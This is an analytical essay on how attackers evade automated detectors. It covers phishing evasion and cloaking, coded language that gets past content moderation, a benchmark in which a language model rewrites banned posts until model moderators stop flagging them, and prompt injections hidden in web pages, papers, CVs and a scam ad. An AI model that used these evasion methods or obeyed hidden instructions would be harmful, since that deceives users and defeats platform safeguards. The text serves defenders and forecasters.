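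The contest measured the resources an attack uses by counting queries, as is common in research. A phisher might well prefer the third-place method, since a few hundred extra queries may cost less than days of skilled work. On a platform that bans an account after one failure, the phisher might instead prefer a method that needs fewer queries. The right measure depends on what is scarce for the attacker. Apruzzese and colleagues' poster quotes a remark that optimisation is less expensive than engineering a tool that can produce a variety of attacks without leaving an obvious common mark on them.

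The research literature offers little help in estimating $c$ and $F$ for a real attacker. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 1,549 papers from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021 and classed 88 as adversarial machine learning. Of those, 78 considered only deep learning. Only three gave a cost in dollars, which covered expenses, and none measured human effort. Papers about attacks usually counted queries, while papers about defences reported how much the defence reduced performance.

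#### What the evidence can't rule out

Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they have not proved their paper's title claim, that real attackers don't compute gradients. One of their last slides repeats the question and answers, "We cannot prove it (yet)." Their poster uses the legal phrase *probatio diabolica*, a proof that is practically impossible to provide. It is hard to tell from a finished web page whether a person or an algorithm chose the background, and Apruzzese and colleagues call for more research into how investigators could do so.

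The study's sampling adds to the uncertainty because it drew on pages that the detector classified with low confidence. A very successful optimised attack could make the detector misclassify a page with high confidence. The company would then have no reason to send that page to an expert, and it would be missing from the sample. The study gives good evidence that phishers use simple tricks and that some of these tricks cause problems for a modern detector, but much weaker evidence that phishers use nothing else.

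An attacker can also optimise without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who makes random changes to a file, keeps whichever helps most, and repeats. This is slower than following a gradient, but the attacker needs only some way to measure how the model responds. For forecasting, whether attackers use automated search at all matters more than whether they guide it with gradients.

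Other reviews have reached similar conclusions, though they are not all independent. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) examines supposedly real-world attacks, most of them from a list kept by MITRE, a US research organisation. It identifies some that would not have achieved a real attacker's goal. In others, academics had attacked a production system without malice, and it was unclear who else would want to attack it.

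*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) says there is still no concrete evidence of anyone using gradients to hide a network intrusion. It cites Apruzzese and colleagues for this, so it should not count as independent evidence. However, it does add a reason to expect simple methods in this field. Intrusion detectors are not designed to return results to outsiders, so an attacker may have no gradients or useful feedback, neither of which is needed to make small changes blindly.

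### The victim has to believe it too

Like the medicine seller's ad, a phishing page has to work on people as well as get past a detector. The success rate in the return formula is therefore the product of two probabilities:

$$p = q \times s$$

where $q$ is the chance that the page gets past the detector and $s$ is the chance that a visitor then falls for it. A trick that raises $q$ may lower $s$ by more.

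Yuan and colleagues measured something close to $s$ in two studies with 235 participants each. They trained a phishing detector and altered phishing pages in four ways that could get past it: adding a row of small images at the bottom, inserting typing errors, making the password visible as the user typed it, or changing the background. They also used some of the real phishing pages from the July 2022 collection. Each participant judged 15 screenshots. Participants in one study saw legitimate and ordinary phishing pages, while those in the other saw legitimate, altered and real evasive pages.

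| Type of phishing page | Share that participants recognised as phishing |
|---|---|
| Ordinary, with no evasion | 51% |
| Altered with typing errors | 85% |
| Altered in the other three ways | 50–56% |
| Real evasive pages from July 2022 | 63% |

Typing errors got pages past the detector but made the pages easier for people to recognise. The other three changes had no statistically significant effect on how well people recognised the pages. Participants rarely mentioned a new background or a visible password, although these are much larger visual changes than a misspelled word.

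Participants failed to recognise ordinary phishing pages 49% of the time and misspelled ones 15%. If visitors behaved the same way, a phisher who added typing errors would, by a rough estimate, need to get past the detector more than three times as often to break even. For example, if ordinary pages had a 10% chance of getting through, misspelled ones would need about 33%. Changing the background would be worthwhile with hardly any improvement in evasion.

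Real visitors may behave differently from Yuan and colleagues' participants, who were told that the study was about phishing and so were probably more suspicious than someone in a hurry to check a parcel delivery. The result for the real evasive pages is also hard to interpret. People recognised them more often than ordinary phishing pages, but the evasion tricks may not have been the reason. When participants commented on these pages, they mentioned the text more often than the logo or the background, so the phishers may just have written them badly.

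### Keeping the detector away from the page

A phisher can use cloaking to avoid having to fool both victims and security scanners with the same page. The phishing site checks who is visiting and shows the fake login page only to likely victims. A security company's scanner may get an error message or a harmless page instead. A model that examines the harmless page can classify it correctly and still miss the attack. The phisher gets past the model without having to fool it, much as an attacker can knock over a stop sign instead of altering it to fool a car's vision system.

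Ousat, Tofighi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Architectural and Operational Dynamics of Phishkits in the Wild*, examined how phishers do this. A phishing kit, or phishkit, is a ready-made package for building and running fake websites. The researchers collected 1,300 kits dating from 2020 to 2023 from a public collection and a security company's daily feed. The kits imitated banks, delivery services, social networks and many other organisations.

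Of the phishing kits studied, 600, or 46%, blocked visitors from a list of internet addresses, including those of search engines, security companies and universities. Another common method, used by 312 kits, was to look up the visitor's internet provider and block certain names. One kit blocked anyone whose provider's name contained the word "University". A phisher who uses this rule doesn't have to keep a list of university addresses up to date or know anything about the model behind a scanner.

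Even these simple methods were missing from 284 kits (21.8%), which had no evasion mechanism. Ousat and colleagues found few kits with advanced features and saw no critical changes in evasion methods over the period. They acknowledge that more sophisticated kits may have escaped detection and so be missing from their collection. Their paper appeared in August 2026, but the kits are from 2023 or earlier, so they can't show whether phishers have changed their methods since.

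Other collections suggest that cloaking is more common. *PhishParrot* (2025), which describes a system for getting past cloaking, cites an earlier study that found it in 96.5% of 2,933 phishing kits. The gap could reflect different kits, different definitions of cloaking, or both. The paper also cites a study of 112,005 phishing sites in which the share using cloaking rose from about 23% to 34% over 2018 and 2019. Site counts and kit counts are not directly comparable, since one popular kit can produce many sites.

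*PhishLumos* (2025) reports that automated tools often failed to retrieve the phishing content from more recent addresses, which Japan's national computer emergency team verified between January 2023 and March 2025. In its breakdown, 38.8% used cloaking or deceptive redirection, and 37.6% were inaccessible or blocked scanners. Some of the inaccessible pages may have been offline, so the second figure probably overstates deliberate evasion. Still, hiding pages from scanners was common well after the kits in the 2026 study were collected.

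#### Which changes are cheap for a phisher?

A phisher whose page does reach a detector can still change some parts of it more easily than others. *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues, 2026) models this with a standard dataset of 11,055 websites, each described by 30 features that could look suspicious, neutral or legitimate. It assigns a cost of one or two units to changes a phisher could make within a day, such as obtaining a free security certificate, and at least four units to changes that take weeks or months, such as building up web traffic or waiting for a new domain to age.

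For each phishing page that a detector had caught, an algorithm found the cheapest set of changes that would make the detector accept the page. The median cost was two units for all four types of model tested, so choosing a more complex model did not raise it. About 80% or more of the changes, depending on the model, involved just three features that were cheap to change. All four models had been very accurate before the evasion attempts.

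If one easy change gets a page past a detector, evading that detector can't cost more than that change. Developers have to stop relying on features that are easy to fake, or make them harder to fake. Removing only some of them may not help. When Allagan and colleagues kept mostly hard-to-fake features but left in the security certificate, the median cost of evasion was still two. But when they also assumed that a phisher could not make the hard-to-fake features look fully legitimate in time, 17% to 19% of pages could not get past some of the models.

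These results come from a benchmark in which the researchers chose the costs, and they do not show what phishers did. A real phisher would also have to discover which changes worked, whereas the algorithm always found the lowest-cost set. But the ordering of the costs is realistic for short campaigns, because a change that takes six weeks is of little use in a campaign that ends within days. Allagan and colleagues cite a study in which the median phishing campaign lasted less than 21 hours and 95% were over within 72 hours.

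#### When phishers share the set-up cost

A short campaign also leaves little time to recover a set-up cost, but phishers can share that cost by using the same kit. Ousat and colleagues found a lot of copied code in the kits they examined. The kits blocked about 5.1 million addresses and address ranges in total, but only 452,717 of these were distinct, and 126 kits used almost identical blocklists. Phishers who copied a blocklist avoided most or all of the work of compiling one.

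A forecaster applying the return formula should therefore treat attackers who can share a set-up cost as a group. In the medicine seller example, one person had to make 2,041 attempts before the optimised attack was worth its $5,000 set-up cost. If a kit developer paid that cost and 100 sellers used the attack, the group would reach the same point after about 20 attempts each. The developer would need a way to charge them, and a widely shared attack would give defenders more examples to learn from. Even so, a forecaster who considers each phisher separately could conclude that an optimised attack is too expensive for any of them, and fail to predict that it will appear in a kit they all use.

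## How do people get banned content past automated moderation?

Content moderation means finding posts that break a platform's rules and removing them, hiding them or limiting how far they spread. People who try to get past moderation have more varied aims than phishers, most of whom want money or passwords. They range from gambling promoters to extremists, and many have broken no rule. They all face the same checks, but each can change a post only in ways that still serve its purpose.

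### The checks a post goes through

Large platforms usually check posts in stages. When someone uploads a picture or video, the platform can first compare its hash, a short code computed from the file's contents, with the hashes of files it has already banned. It looks for hashes that are identical or very similar. This check is quick, but it can't recognise new content that doesn't closely resemble a banned file.

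A content moderation classifier, a model that decides whether a post breaks the rules, can judge new material. Facebook's Rosen (2019) wrote in *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack* that such a model needs many thousands of examples of the content it should detect. Platforms have begun to use language models for this job, according to *EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a test of such models by a team at Alibaba. A language model reads the post alongside written rules and returns a verdict, often with a reason. Because it reads both as text, some people put instructions to the model in their content, as on the scam page for "military" glasses.

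Automated moderation may send doubtful posts to a person. The Oversight Board (2026), which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, describes a case in which someone posted footage of a Serbian protest with captions and sound that made it look like a rally in the Netherlands for Rodrigo Duterte, the former Philippine president. A Meta classifier flagged the post as possible misinformation, and Meta queued it for outside fact-checkers. The original post has had around 100,000 views.

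Users can also report posts that are already public. Their reports go to human reviewers, of whom Facebook had about 15,000 in 2019.

Each stage tells the person who posts something different. Platforms vary, but the usual pattern is roughly this:

| Stage | What it looks for | What the poster learns |
|---|---|---|
| Matching | Files the platform has already banned | The upload fails at once |
| Classifier or language model | Content that breaks a rule | A quick yes or no, usually without a score or a full explanation |
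| Human review | Doubtful or reported posts | A decision after a delay, with little sign of what prompted it |
| User reports | Public posts that someone objects to | Nothing until the post disappears, perhaps days later |

Some platforms also show a post to fewer people without telling its author, a practice users call shadowbanning. The author sees only a low view count, which could also mean the post was dull.

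The early stages are therefore the easiest to learn from, because someone whose upload fails at once can change it and try again. People can learn much less from Facebook's spam system because its signals are delayed and mixed.

### A video that had to stay recognisable

On 15 March 2019, a gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the killings live on Facebook. According to Rosen, the video had fewer than 200 views during the broadcast, and nobody reported it in that time. The first report came 29 minutes after the video began and 12 minutes after it ended. Facebook prioritized reports about recent live videos only if they concerned suicide, so it handled this one through a slower procedure. The video had about 4,000 views before Facebook removed it.

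Facebook's classifier had missed it too. Rosen said this was because the company had few videos of this kind to train on, and because the model had to tell a real shooting from footage of a video game. If it flagged thousands of game videos, reviewers might overlook a real attack.

After that, the problem was copies. In *Update on New Zealand*, an earlier statement from Facebook, Sonderby (2019) said that the company had hashed the original video so that its systems could automatically remove visually similar ones. Of the about 1.5 million copies that Facebook removed in the first 24 hours, it blocked more than 1.2 million, or roughly 80%, at upload and removed about 300,000 after they had appeared. Nobody knows what share of all copies the upload checks stopped, because Facebook could not count the ones it missed.

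Matching failed on some copies because there were so many versions. Facebook found more than 800 visually distinct ones, and Pacific Media Watch later reported a letter in which Sheryl Sandberg, then the company's chief operating officer, put the number of edited versions at 900. Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* gives a still later figure of 4.5 million removals, but this covers all content related to the attack and isn't comparable with the count of copies.

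Rosen describes a core group who kept uploading new edits designed to defeat detection. They wanted people to see the attack, so they could change how the video looked but had to keep the events in it recognisable. Gilmer and colleagues call such changes content-preserving perturbations, and the pirate who streams a boxing match needs them too.

But many altered copies came from people who weren't trying to evade anything. Some people filmed a television or computer screen with a phone and sent the recording to a friend. Some websites cut the video and re-recorded it in other formats to attract visitors. Other people shared it to condemn the killer, and Facebook banned those copies as well. A screen recording made for convenience could be as hard to match as an edit made to deceive.

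Facebook responded by matching the soundtrack, which caught some copies whose picture had changed too much. Matching sound is a good choice if the people spreading a video need its sound as well as its picture, because a matcher is stronger when it relies on something the uploader wants to keep. Similarly, Allagan and colleagues found that phishing detectors were weak when they relied on things a phisher could easily change. Facebook also shared more than 800 versions of the video with other companies through a joint database, so that an edit that got past one platform would be less useful on the next.

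Extremists who don't need to show a particular event have more freedom in how they disguise their content. *Malicious earworms and useful memes* (2025), a study of the far right on TikTok, describes users who convey hateful meaning through sound, which is subtler than misspelling a word. When the researchers checked later, very few of the videos and accounts had disappeared, even where the hate was explicit. They suggest this may be partly because TikTok relies on user reports. A video that mainly reaches people who agree with it will draw few reports, so extremists recruiting sympathisers may be less likely to be caught this way than those who want to shock the public.

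### Coded spelling and the people who use it

On TikTok, people write "le$bean" for "lesbian" and "seggs" for "sex". This is algospeak, language altered so that people will understand it but automated moderation won't catch it. Steen, Yurechko and Klug (2023) interviewed 19 creators for *You Can (Not) Say What You Want*, one of the first academic studies of algospeak. They found that creators change or invent words to keep TikTok from unjustly restricting their videos. The sample is large enough to show that this motive exists, but not how common it is.

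Other work also describes users who want to reach an audience with something the rules allow. *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities* (2024) reports that some users worry about words such as "lesbian" or "dead" in a caption. *How journalists can decode 'algospeak' on social media* describes a creator who began to disguise the names of body parts after having posts about health flagged. But Klug, Steen and Yurechko (2023) found in *How Algorithm Awareness Impacts Algospeak Use on TikTok* that algospeak often gets in the way of making good content.

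People who do break the rules use the same methods. *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild* (2026) examined 1,755 potentially harmful videos from teenagers' feeds on Douyin and Kwai, two Chinese video apps. The researchers found 13 types of coded language, which appeared in the titles, captions, on-screen text or speech of at least 11.05% of the videos (about 194). They call this a conservative estimate because they could count only the codes they recognised.

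A platform therefore can't treat a strange spelling as evidence of bad intent. If it bans every disguised word, it will remove the health educator along with the people the rule was meant for. The educator may even have learned to disguise words because of the platform's moderation, since each wrongful removal gives an honest user a reason to learn codes. As more honest users write in code, a code reveals less about its author. Reducing wrongful removals might do more to make coded posts suspicious again than adding words to a blocklist would.

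Banning a code has only a temporary effect. Daniel Klug, who co-wrote two of these studies, told the journalism site that TikTok soon detects a new spelling, so people move to another. *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (2026) describes a cycle in which platforms ban terms, users alter them, and users then turn to images and sounds that members of the group recognise. Some of these have no obvious connection to eating disorders, such as K-pop imagery, which was less commonly associated with pro-eating-disorder videos before the early 2020s.

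#### How much disguise can a message bear?

Disguising a text to get it past automated moderation also risks making it hard for people to understand. In *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026) tried to measure this trade-off. They wrote 20 sentences of COVID-19 misinformation and altered each one using each of seven kinds of disguise at five levels, from about 10% of the words to about 50%, which produced 700 altered sentences. Seven language models then judged whether each sentence contained misinformation and tried to reconstruct the original words.

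The researchers fitted S-shaped curves to the results and looked for the midpoint, where half the sentences escaped detection or half were no longer understood. They call the second midpoint the point of "majority understandable modulation" when it applies to most of an audience. Beyond that point, more disguise may still help text evade the detector, but most readers can't understand it.

For GPT-4o-mini, the results depended heavily on the kind of disguise. It took an average of 2.7 code words to get half the sentences past the detector, but a single code word made the model fail at reconstruction in about 60% of cases. With spellings that imitate a word's sound, it took more than five altered words to get half the sentences past the detector, but the model could usually reconstruct them at every level tested.

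Real users evidently find code words useful, although this result suggests they are a poor tactic, since the reader stopped understanding the text before the detector stopped catching it. The likely explanation is that the "reader" was a language model that belonged to no group and had to restore the original wording almost exactly. Someone who has followed an account for months already knows its codes. Fillies and colleagues expect this, since in their theory shared background lets people understand more heavily disguised text.

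For a forecaster, the attacker's goal therefore includes the intended audience. Someone who wants to mislead the general public can disguise a post only lightly, because strangers need to understand it at first sight, and this makes it easier to detect. A closed community can use codes that outsiders don't understand, which the platform will probably have to learn from members, reports or investigations.

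### A message the victim has to read

A harasser needs a threat to get past moderation but still be clear to a victim who won't make an effort to decode it. Yang, Malloy and colleagues (2026), in *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss*, hid short abusive or threatening messages inside harmless reviews and used layout and formatting to make the hidden words stand out. A person notices the pattern, but a model that receives only a string of text may not.

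The researchers combined different ways of splitting, placing and styling the words into 108 versions, then tested them on people in two rounds. In the first, 120 participants compared versions in pairs, and the researchers kept the best 21. In the second, 250 participants looked for harmful content in single texts and typed out what they found. Ten versions passed a threshold of 80% recognition.

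For the test with one attempt per message, the researchers ran the top altered version, which 92% of participants had recognised, against ten moderation systems. GPT-4o had flagged 89% to 100% of the plain messages, depending on the category, but flagged less than 5% of the altered ones. Azure's moderation service was among the most resistant, but caught no more than 17% in any category. With up to three attempts, the researchers report that detection was below 1% across the systems they tested, while over 86% of people still recognised the message.

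Older automated attacks, which swap characters or words, did much worse on the same material, getting past the systems between 5% and 63% of the time. Those methods keep their changes small, but a harasser doesn't need to.

Much of the effect, however, seems to come from mixing the abusive words into harmless text, which is simpler than the visual tricks. Against Perspective API, a widely used toxicity detector, mixing alone let about 70% escape detection, and adding the visual cues raised this to 99%. Mixing is much the same idea as the spammers' good-word attack, and someone who had never heard of this research might well come up with it on their own.

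The recognition rates are probably too high for everyday use, because participants knew the study concerned harmful language and knew to look for it. A person scrolling through comments pays less attention. Participants weren't simply guessing, since people shown only harmless texts in the same format reported harm about 3% of the time. Several of the systems, including GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, are well behind current models, and the weakness might shrink if a platform gave its model a screenshot of the post.

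Yang and colleagues don't show that harassers use this method. It would get a harasser's message to the victim, but everyone else would see it too, and any of them could report it to a reviewer, who would also see it. The method would therefore suit someone who needs only a few minutes of exposure better than a seller, who wants an ad to stay up.

### Sellers who can try again

Sellers and gambling promoters need customers to be able to reach them. They can disguise the offer and the invitation to get in touch, but the ad fails if customers can't work out the phone number or account name. The contact details are therefore the hardest part of the post to disguise and a sensible place for a platform to look.

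*EvoHarmBench*, published in August 2026, has the best recent data on how people write posts that evade moderation. Jian and colleagues collected 5,002 posts from Chinese shopping, social media and local-service platforms, each of which had escaped moderation until a user reported it. Five professional moderators recorded each post's type of violation, plain meaning and method of disguise. The posts cover pornography, gambling and fraud, abuse, spam, and "traffic diversion", which means luring users away from the platform, often with contact details. The people who wrote the posts disguised them with words that sound alike, characters split into parts, inserted symbols and coded expressions.

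Real people have used each of these methods successfully at least once. The collection can't show how common disguise is, because the researchers used a language model to select posts that appeared to contain it. The collection also leaves out failed attempts and successes that nobody reported.

#### Twelve rounds of rewriting

The researchers used the posts to test what happens when an attacker can learn from rejection. They sorted the posts into 229 clusters, each with 5 to 25 posts with a similar purpose and disguise. A language model acted as the attacker and rewrote all the posts in a cluster using one strategy. The moderator under test passed or blocked each rewrite and gave a reason. The attacking model then assessed whether the strategy had been too obvious or too obscure and proposed a new one, which it kept only if it raised the score. This process ran for twelve rounds.

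The score for a strategy $s$ on a cluster $\mathcal{X}$ is

$$\text{Score}(s;\mathcal{X}) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{X}|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{X}} b_x\, c_x$$

Here $|\mathcal{X}|$ is the number of posts in the cluster. For each post $x$, $b_x$ is 1 if the moderator passes the rewritten version and 0 if it blocks it. The term $c_x$ measures how well the harmful meaning survives. A model rates this from 1 to 5, and subtracting 1 and dividing by 4 converts the rating to a value from 0 to 1. A rewrite that nobody can understand scores 0 even if the moderator passes it.

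In the headline results, a rewrite succeeds if the moderator passes it and $c_x$ is at least 0.5 (a rating of 3 or more), and fails otherwise. Suppose a strategy rewrites four gambling ads. The moderator blocks one and passes three, which are rated 5, 3 and 2. The score is (0 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25) ÷ 4, or about 0.44. The success rate is 50%, because the ad rated 2 is too obscure to count as a success.

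The researchers tested thirteen moderators. Seven were leading language models, such as GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The other six were three small open models, each in its original form and in a version the researchers had fine-tuned, or trained further, on examples of moderation. The table gives average success rates after twelve rounds.

| Type of post | Seven leading models | Six small models |
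|---|---|---|
| Pornography | 91.7% | 93.4% |
| Gambling and fraud | 89.8% | 99.7% |
| Traffic diversion | 82.2% | 86.0% |
| Spam | 78.0% | 82.9% |
| Abuse | 62.5% | 95.3% |
| All posts | 80.3% | 91.2% |

The attack success rate against the leading models ranged from 73.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 88.8% for GLM 5.1. These models were best at catching abuse. Jian and colleagues suggest that the other categories are more vulnerable because their vocabulary is flexible or coded, and an insult does have to sound hostile to hurt. But small models missed nearly all the rewritten abuse, so abuse can't be very hard to disguise in itself.

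Fine-tuning the small models on 5,000 real posts from a moderation platform, half of them harmful, helped little. The attack's success rate against one model fell from 92.2% to 89.1%, but it rose slightly against the other two, from 91.2% to 91.4% and from 90.6% to 92.5%. Training on examples of past disguises did not prepare the models for an attacker who changes disguise after every failure.

#### One attempt or twelve?

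To measure how much the rewriting contributed, the researchers also gave the leading models the original posts. The models missed 38.4% of the originals on average, compared with 80.3% after twelve rounds of rewriting. Most of the increase came in the early rounds. In one cluster of gambling promotions, the models caught every original but missed 85.7% of the rewritten versions.

The 38.4% miss rate is for posts that were already disguised and had each got past a real platform's checks. A model that misses 38.4% of such posts may catch nearly all banned content that is written plainly. The models were also told to pass a post when the evidence was insufficient. This leniency could have raised the miss rate both before and after rewriting, but Jian and colleagues point out that it can't explain the increase by itself, because the instructions were the same both times.

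The success rate depends heavily on which model attacks. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, the main attacking model, succeeded 73.0% of the time against Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 39.9% for Qwen3-32B, a smaller model, and 12.3% for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5's rate was low mostly because it refused, added warnings or wrote something that complied with the rules. A seller automating this would need a capable model that will do the task, and anyone can download such models.

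Real sellers also get much less feedback. In the test, the attacker received a verdict and a reason for up to 25 posts in each of twelve rounds, around 300 in total, without being banned. A seller would have to submit those posts from accounts that the platform could close, and would usually see no reason. However, a seller could practise privately on a different model and submit only the finished posts. When the researchers gave finished rewrites to moderators that had played no part in their development, 49% to 55% still succeeded, though a platform's own combination of checks might block more of them than another language model did.

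I would put most weight on a different limit, which is readability.

The model that rated each rewrite saw the original beside it, but a customer would see only the rewrite. For contact details, a rating of 3 counts as a success even though it means a reader needs substantial reasoning to recover them, and few people would make that effort to reach a gambling site they had never heard of.

Human judges checked 438 rewrites that had got past a moderator. They found that 83.8% of those the model had rated readable still conveyed the harmful meaning, as did 77% of those it had rated too obscure, so the rating hardly separates the two groups. Jian and colleagues call their average success rate of 80.3% a conservative lower bound because the model rejected many rewrites that people accepted. But it also accepted some that people rejected. Counting only 83.8% of the successes lowers the rate to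 about 67%, and adding back the wrongly rejected rewrites would raise it by an unknown amount, so the true figure could be above or below 80.3%.

The test covers only Chinese text, which has many sound-alike words and characters that can be split into parts. It includes no pictures, links, account histories or user reports, and it doesn't measure how often the moderators block innocent posts. It is good evidence that a persistent attacker with a capable model can get past a language model moderating alone, but much weaker evidence of how many sellers will become such attackers.

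### Flooding moderators with false alarms

Someone might also want a moderation system to flag too much. If harmless posts fill the review queue, human reviewers have less time for harmful ones. Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019), in *Better the Devil you Know*, tested an early version of this attack on Clarifai's commercial moderation model, which sorted images as safe, suggestive, explicit, gore or drugs.

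Researchers started with 30 images of handwritten digits, clothing and random noise, all of which a model had correctly classified as safe. An optimised attack made small changes to each image until the model put it in an objectionable category. This worked for all 30 images, with about 3,000 queries on average and a mean confidence of 0.7. The researchers imagined an attacker uploading large numbers of such images from fake accounts.

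The experiment shows that the attack was possible in 2019, but someone with this goal would have had easier options. Sehwag and colleagues mention that the Metropolitan Police in London had software that mistook pictures of deserts for nudity. An attacker who knew of such a mistake could upload ordinary photographs of deserts, without querying the classifier or running an algorithm. They could also report innocent posts in bulk, which doesn't involve the classifier. And once a platform has cleared a doctored image, it can use matching to recognise later copies, so the attacker would have to keep making new images.

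Few people gain directly from wasting a reviewer's time, but doing so could help someone who has harmful material ready to post while the queue is long, or who wants to disrupt the platform. Rosen's worry about video games suggests that a platform should prepare for overload even if no such attacker exists, because a popular new game might cause it by accident.

### What the goals would have predicted

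If a platform had listed these people's goals at the start of 2019 and what each group needed to preserve, it could have predicted that sellers would keep their contact details recoverable, extremists would keep the attack visible, and harassers would keep their words legible to the victim. It could also have predicted that people would use pictures and sound to convey their meaning once text filters improved, since neither their goals nor their audiences depend on written text. The platform could then have checked contact details and soundtracks, and treated repeated small edits from the same accounts as a sign that someone was learning from rejection.

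The same list of attackers' goals would have missed the people who filmed their televisions. They weren't trying to evade anything, but they helped produce the variety that defeated Facebook's matching. The list would probably have missed the health educator too, if it included only malicious actors. Her goal was as easy to understand as a seller's, but someone had to realize that she had a reason to avoid the filter.

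The platform also couldn't have worked out the particular codes in advance. A platform that knows people want to share pro-eating-disorder material still can't predict that they will use K-pop as a code, and it can't work out which disguise a given model will miss by reasoning about gamblers. It can find the disguises a model misses by testing before launch. To find the codes, it has to watch what people post, and it will usually learn a new one after the community has been using it for some time.

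## What do hidden instructions on the web show about attackers' aims?

Hidden instructions reveal more about what an attacker wants than an odd spelling or a cropped picture, which leaves a platform to guess. Anyone who writes a hidden instruction has to state what the AI system should do, such as recommend a shop, approve an ad or pay an account. Researchers have collected thousands of these instructions from public web pages. They are good evidence of what people try to get from AI systems that read the web, although an instruction to send someone $5,000 could come from a thief, an experimenter or someone joking.

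### Why an AI system may obey a web page

Suppose someone asks an AI assistant whether a hotel is any good. The assistant's software does roughly the following.

1. It starts with the developer's standing instructions, known as the system prompt, which might ask for short and honest answers.
2. It adds the user's question.
3. It fetches the hotel's web page, often strips out the layout, and adds the remaining text.
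4. It passes everything to a language model as one sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words), and the model writes a reply.

If a hotel's owner adds a line to its web page asking AI systems to call it the best in town, a model reading the page receives that line in the same sequence as the developer's instructions. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining prompt injection*, points out that nothing inside the sequence marks one part as the developer's orders. Developers can add labels, but these are also text that attackers can imitate. The model has learned to follow instructions and has to work out from context which ones apply. It will usually, but not always, ignore the hotel's line.

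The third step can make the problem worse. A guest can't see white text on a white background, but once the software has removed the colours, the model can't tell that text from the description of the rooms.

The consequences depend on what the system can do. An assistant that only writes summaries might produce a flattering one of the hotel, while an agent that can spend money might book a room. Developers can mark web text as untrusted, train models to prioritize the developer's instructions, and require a person's approval for payments. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, warns that engineers can't fix this problem once and then stop working on it.

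### Old trades with a new reader

Hidden text is much older than language models. Walsh (2026), in *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years*, notes that website owners were using white text on white backgrounds 25 years ago for search engine optimisation (SEO), which means getting pages to rank higher in search results. Walsh adds that the trick has now turned up in a US court filing.

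Hidden instructions have an advantage over most disguises for anyone who has to persuade both a machine and a person. Unlike typing errors on a phishing page, a hidden instruction may help persuade the machine without affecting the visitor, who never sees it. Adding one also takes almost no effort, so it can be worthwhile even if it rarely works. The main risk is embarrassment or punishment if someone finds the text.

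#### Recommendations

Microsoft's security researchers described a version of search manipulation in February 2026. Some companies' websites have a "Summarize with AI" button, which opens the visitor's AI assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains a request to summarize the page and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant saves that instruction to its memory, it may favour the company weeks later, when the visitor asks about something else.

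This differs slightly from the hotel example because the assistant receives the instruction as if the visitor had typed it, so a model that had learned to distrust web pages might still follow it.

Over 60 days, the researchers looked at links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 such prompts from 31 companies, in fields including health, finance and law. All were real businesses, and one sold security products. Companies can create the links with free tools, which their makers advertise as an "SEO growth hack for LLMs". Microsoft compares the practice with search manipulation and with adware, software that keeps showing people unwanted advertisements.

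Microsoft's examples of harm, such as a business that loses its reserves on a biased investment tip, are hypothetical. The researchers found that the prompts' effect varied between assistants and over time, and they could no longer reproduce several earlier cases in Microsoft's Copilot. The report is good evidence that ordinary marketers want to influence AI assistants, but not that they have succeeded. A forecast that considered only criminals would not have included any of the 31 companies in the report.

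#### Academic papers

Some researchers have hidden text in their own papers to try to get good reviews. Journals and conferences ask other experts to review submissions, and some reviewers use AI systems to help, whether or not the rules allow it. In *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, Lin (2025) found 18 papers on the preprint server arXiv in July 2025 that contained hidden instructions. Ten asked for a positive review, three asked the AI to recommend acceptance, and two asked for both. The other three outlined the whole review, including which strengths to praise and which minor faults to mention.

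One author defended the practice as a trap for reviewers who break the rules by using AI. Lin doesn't accept this as a general excuse. Teachers who want to catch students using AI hide requests for irrelevant words in their assignments, and a reviewer trap could work the same way without helping the author. All 18 papers contained instructions that would help the author. However, Lin found the papers by searching for phrases such as requests for a positive review, so he would probably have missed any neutral traps, and his count can't be used to estimate how common they are.

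The count also leaves out authors who removed the text before posting their papers publicly. Near-identical wording in many of the papers suggests that authors copied one another, and *Publish to Perish* (2025) mentions that people had already raised the idea on social media and in unpublished work. A forecaster could have predicted this tactic by reading academics' jokes or complaints.

The instructions can work. Lin cites an experiment in which injected text raised review scores from 5.34 to 7.99. But in his own tests, hidden instructions made no difference when the user explicitly asked the AI for critical comments.

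Authors can also get better scores from an AI reviewer by polishing their writing, which is safer than hiding instructions. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes research in which rewriting papers without changing their scientific content raised AI review scores by an average of 0.45 points. The gain is modest, but editors have no hidden text to find, and polishing a paper isn't misconduct. If journals start scanning for hidden instructions, I expect more authors to optimise their style instead.

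#### Job applications

Applicants have long padded their CVs, and Lin reports that some now add white text aimed at automated screening systems. Public web pages contain few examples, probably because most people send their CVs directly to employers. Unit 42 found one on a personal website, where hidden text asked AI systems to rate the owner as extremely qualified. Some employers also hide instructions in application forms to expose applicants who have an AI agent fill in the form.

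### Twenty-four attempts on one page

The scam page for "military" glasses is an example of advertising fraud. Unit 42 found 24 injection attempts in the page's code, all meant to get the ad approved. Some of the text was too small to see, off the edge of the screen or the same colour as the background. Other attempts encoded the instruction, split it into pieces, translated it into several languages, or used a script to assemble it after the page had loaded. At least one included the claim that a compliance team had already checked the ad.

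The code included labels for some of the techniques, as if someone had worked through a list. That would make sense for a seller with only black-box access, who doesn't know which parts of a page the reviewer reads and needs only one of the 24 attempts to succeed. Whoever built the page apparently wanted to sell glasses, since it had a fake discount, invented customer comments and a link to a shop, though the labels would also fit an experiment.

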